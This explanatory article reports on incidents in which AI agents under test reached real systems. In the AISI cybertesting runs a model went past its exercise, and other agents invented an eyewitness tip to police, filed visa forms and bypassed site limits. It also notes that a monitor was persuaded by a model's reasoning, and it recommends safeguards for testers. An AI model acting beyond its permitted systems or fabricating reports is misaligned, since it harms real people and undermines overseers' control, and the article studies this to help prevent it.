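The re-enactments can't show how often a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one, because they are simulations. A model that called them simulated was right, and it may have had good grounds, such as messages that read as if a language model had written them. The re-enactments measure how a model behaves once it has decided that nothing is real. Only the replays of the actual incidents test the mistaken belief itself, and in those a single true sentence made Mythos 5 abandon its original route. This suggests that an accurate prompt could have prevented at least some of the harm.

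Another set of runs separates the two explanations better, because an accidental connection can't account for what the model did. The UK's AISI tested Mythos 5 in a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

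The set-up therefore explains how the models in the four incidents reached real systems, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5 then ignored so much evidence that the systems were real, but the way developers train agents may be part of the reason. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. It was right each time that they were fake, because the training environments were simulations. Anthropic suggests that models trained this way may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

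Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models were at fault. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, but doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) cover a different subject in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they based only on Anthropic's August report and describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic itself has become less confident, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", partly because of the incidents.

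### Mistakes on real websites

Similar problems occur in tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases where Claude submitted forms on real websites when it should not have, or worked around restrictions on data. The company judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

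Anthropic sent Claude Haiku 4.5 to random websites to complete tasks. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model invented an eyewitness account and submitted it to the Philadelphia police as a tip about a real unsolved murder. Neither the police nor Anthropic noticed until Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28. The instruction quoted in the article's title leaves the model to decide what counts as destructive, and submitting a web form may not look destructive. "Fill in the form but do not submit it" would have left much less room for error.

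*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes 20 incomplete visa applications that agents sent to the US State Department in May and August after their practice environments failed to load. A missing simulator is dangerous if the agent can still reach the real system, because it still has a task to finish and can only finish it there. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

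### Describing the environment to an agent

A description of the practice shop could read:

> The order database is a copy made at 09:00 today. The payment service is simulated and moves no money. The email account is live. You may read and change orders in the copy. Do not send email, and do not contact any other system, even if you can reach it. If anything you see contradicts this description, stop and report it. Stopping will not count against you.

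The first three sentences are claims, and each one has to be true. The next two are instructions, which still apply if a claim turns out to be false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out rules for outside testers, recommends writing limits as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If an agent is told that it has no access and then finds a connection, it has some reason to think that the internet it has found is fake. The instruction gives it no such reason and still forbids using the connection.

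A description's list of permitted systems matters as much as its claims about what is real and what is simulated. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but treated being able to reach it as permission. The description should therefore name the systems and actions the agent may use and rule out everything else, including other systems the agent can reach.

**The program should check the claims before each run**, because the connection may have changed since the last check. It can make a harmless request to an outside address from inside the environment and cancel the run if it gets an answer. It should also confirm that the database is the copy and the payment service is the stand-in. Anthropic's rules for testers add a check that the task can be solved within its limits, since an agent with an impossible task tends to look for solutions outside them. The run should end if a practice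 system fails to load or goes down partway through.

**Reminders of the limits work better close to the action.** When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its limits right before its next step, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% with one turn in between, in 40% with three, and never without a reminder. The real run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a line at the top of the prompt would have been a long way back. The surrounding program can insert a short reminder before every action that is hard to undo.

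It is better to tell an agent at the start that it can stop if a fault makes the task impossible. In another set of replays, the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty in that case. It always did so within four turns of losing its intended target. When the researchers started the replay later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time.

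**Developers should not leave the decision to the agent alone.** An agent that has convinced itself that it is in a simulation won't see a conflict to report. A separate monitor can compare the agent's actions with the description and end the run, but it needs its own copy of the facts. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

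Telling an agent that it is in a simulation can conflict with the purpose of a test, because the agent may behave differently if it knows. The tester can leave out whether the environment is real without saying anything false, and can set limits that would be acceptable in either case. If the test requires a destructive action, the description can permit that action on a named system.

People rarely describe real work this carefully. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, says that clearer targets and limits might have prevented some of the failures, but that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. An agent in the kettle shop should therefore treat a system as real unless its operator has said otherwise, and ask before doing anything there that it can't undo.
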